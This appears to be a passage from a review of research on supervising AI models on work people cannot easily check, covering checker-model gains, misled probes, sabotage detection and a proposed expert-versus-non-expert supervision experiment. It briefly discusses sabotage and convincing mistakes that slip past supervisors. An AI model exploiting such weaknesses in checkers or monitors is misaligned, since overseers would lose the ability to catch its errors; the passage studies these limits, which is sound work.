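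Using one model to check another's answers is least safe when the two models are similar. Lu and colleagues measure the gain from checking as the share of approved answers that are correct minus the share of answers that were correct before checking. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and the checker approves 90% of its correct answers. If the checker also approves 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of approved answers are correct, a gain of 22 points. If it approves 70% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 6 points. In the experiments, the gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

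The gains were also consistently larger for some mathematical and logical tasks than for other tasks. Those are the tasks that people can most often check in another way.

### How close these experiments come to uncheckable work

The most favourable results mostly come from standard questions with settled answers. They show that a model can contain knowledge missing from its supervisor's labels, and that training can draw it out. They are much weaker evidence about questions that no one has answered, because the model may not contain the relevant knowledge. The blog-post experiment is the best favourable evidence because people do badly at its task, which is to guess an author's sex. But that is a simple judgement that doesn't require a long chain of argument.

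Some of the unfavourable experiments are closer to real use. People who sort political claims by accuracy would face the same overlap between accuracy and political leaning that misled most of the probes, and anyone looking for sabotage would have mostly harmless examples. The experiment with the worthless professor is less realistic, although real prompts often do mention what somebody believes. Together, the experiments show that good results on ordinary benchmarks are not enough to trust these methods on work that can't be checked, though they don't give a failure rate for today's models on such work.

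Models' skill at writing is little evidence about work that people judge badly. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so models have had direct feedback on it. They are replying to a more hopeful view, that training on a growing range of checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that can't be checked, and that models' skill at writing already shows this happening.

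Written rules for scoring such work may miss part of what matters. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared models trained directly on human judgements with the best programs and written criteria they could find. The trained models predicted the judgements better in all seven fields, including mathematics and coding. The judgements recorded which work people accepted, rewarded or voted for, not whether it was correct, so the difference doesn't measure errors. But it suggests that a complete checklist of what experts consider good research would be hard to write.

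A closer imitation of the real problem would use tasks that experts can judge and other people can't. Bowkis and colleagues propose that non-experts supervise a model on such tasks, with or without help from other AI systems, while experts supply the hidden answers. The experiment would then include convincing mistakes that get past a supervisor, though its results would still come only from questions that the experts can answer.
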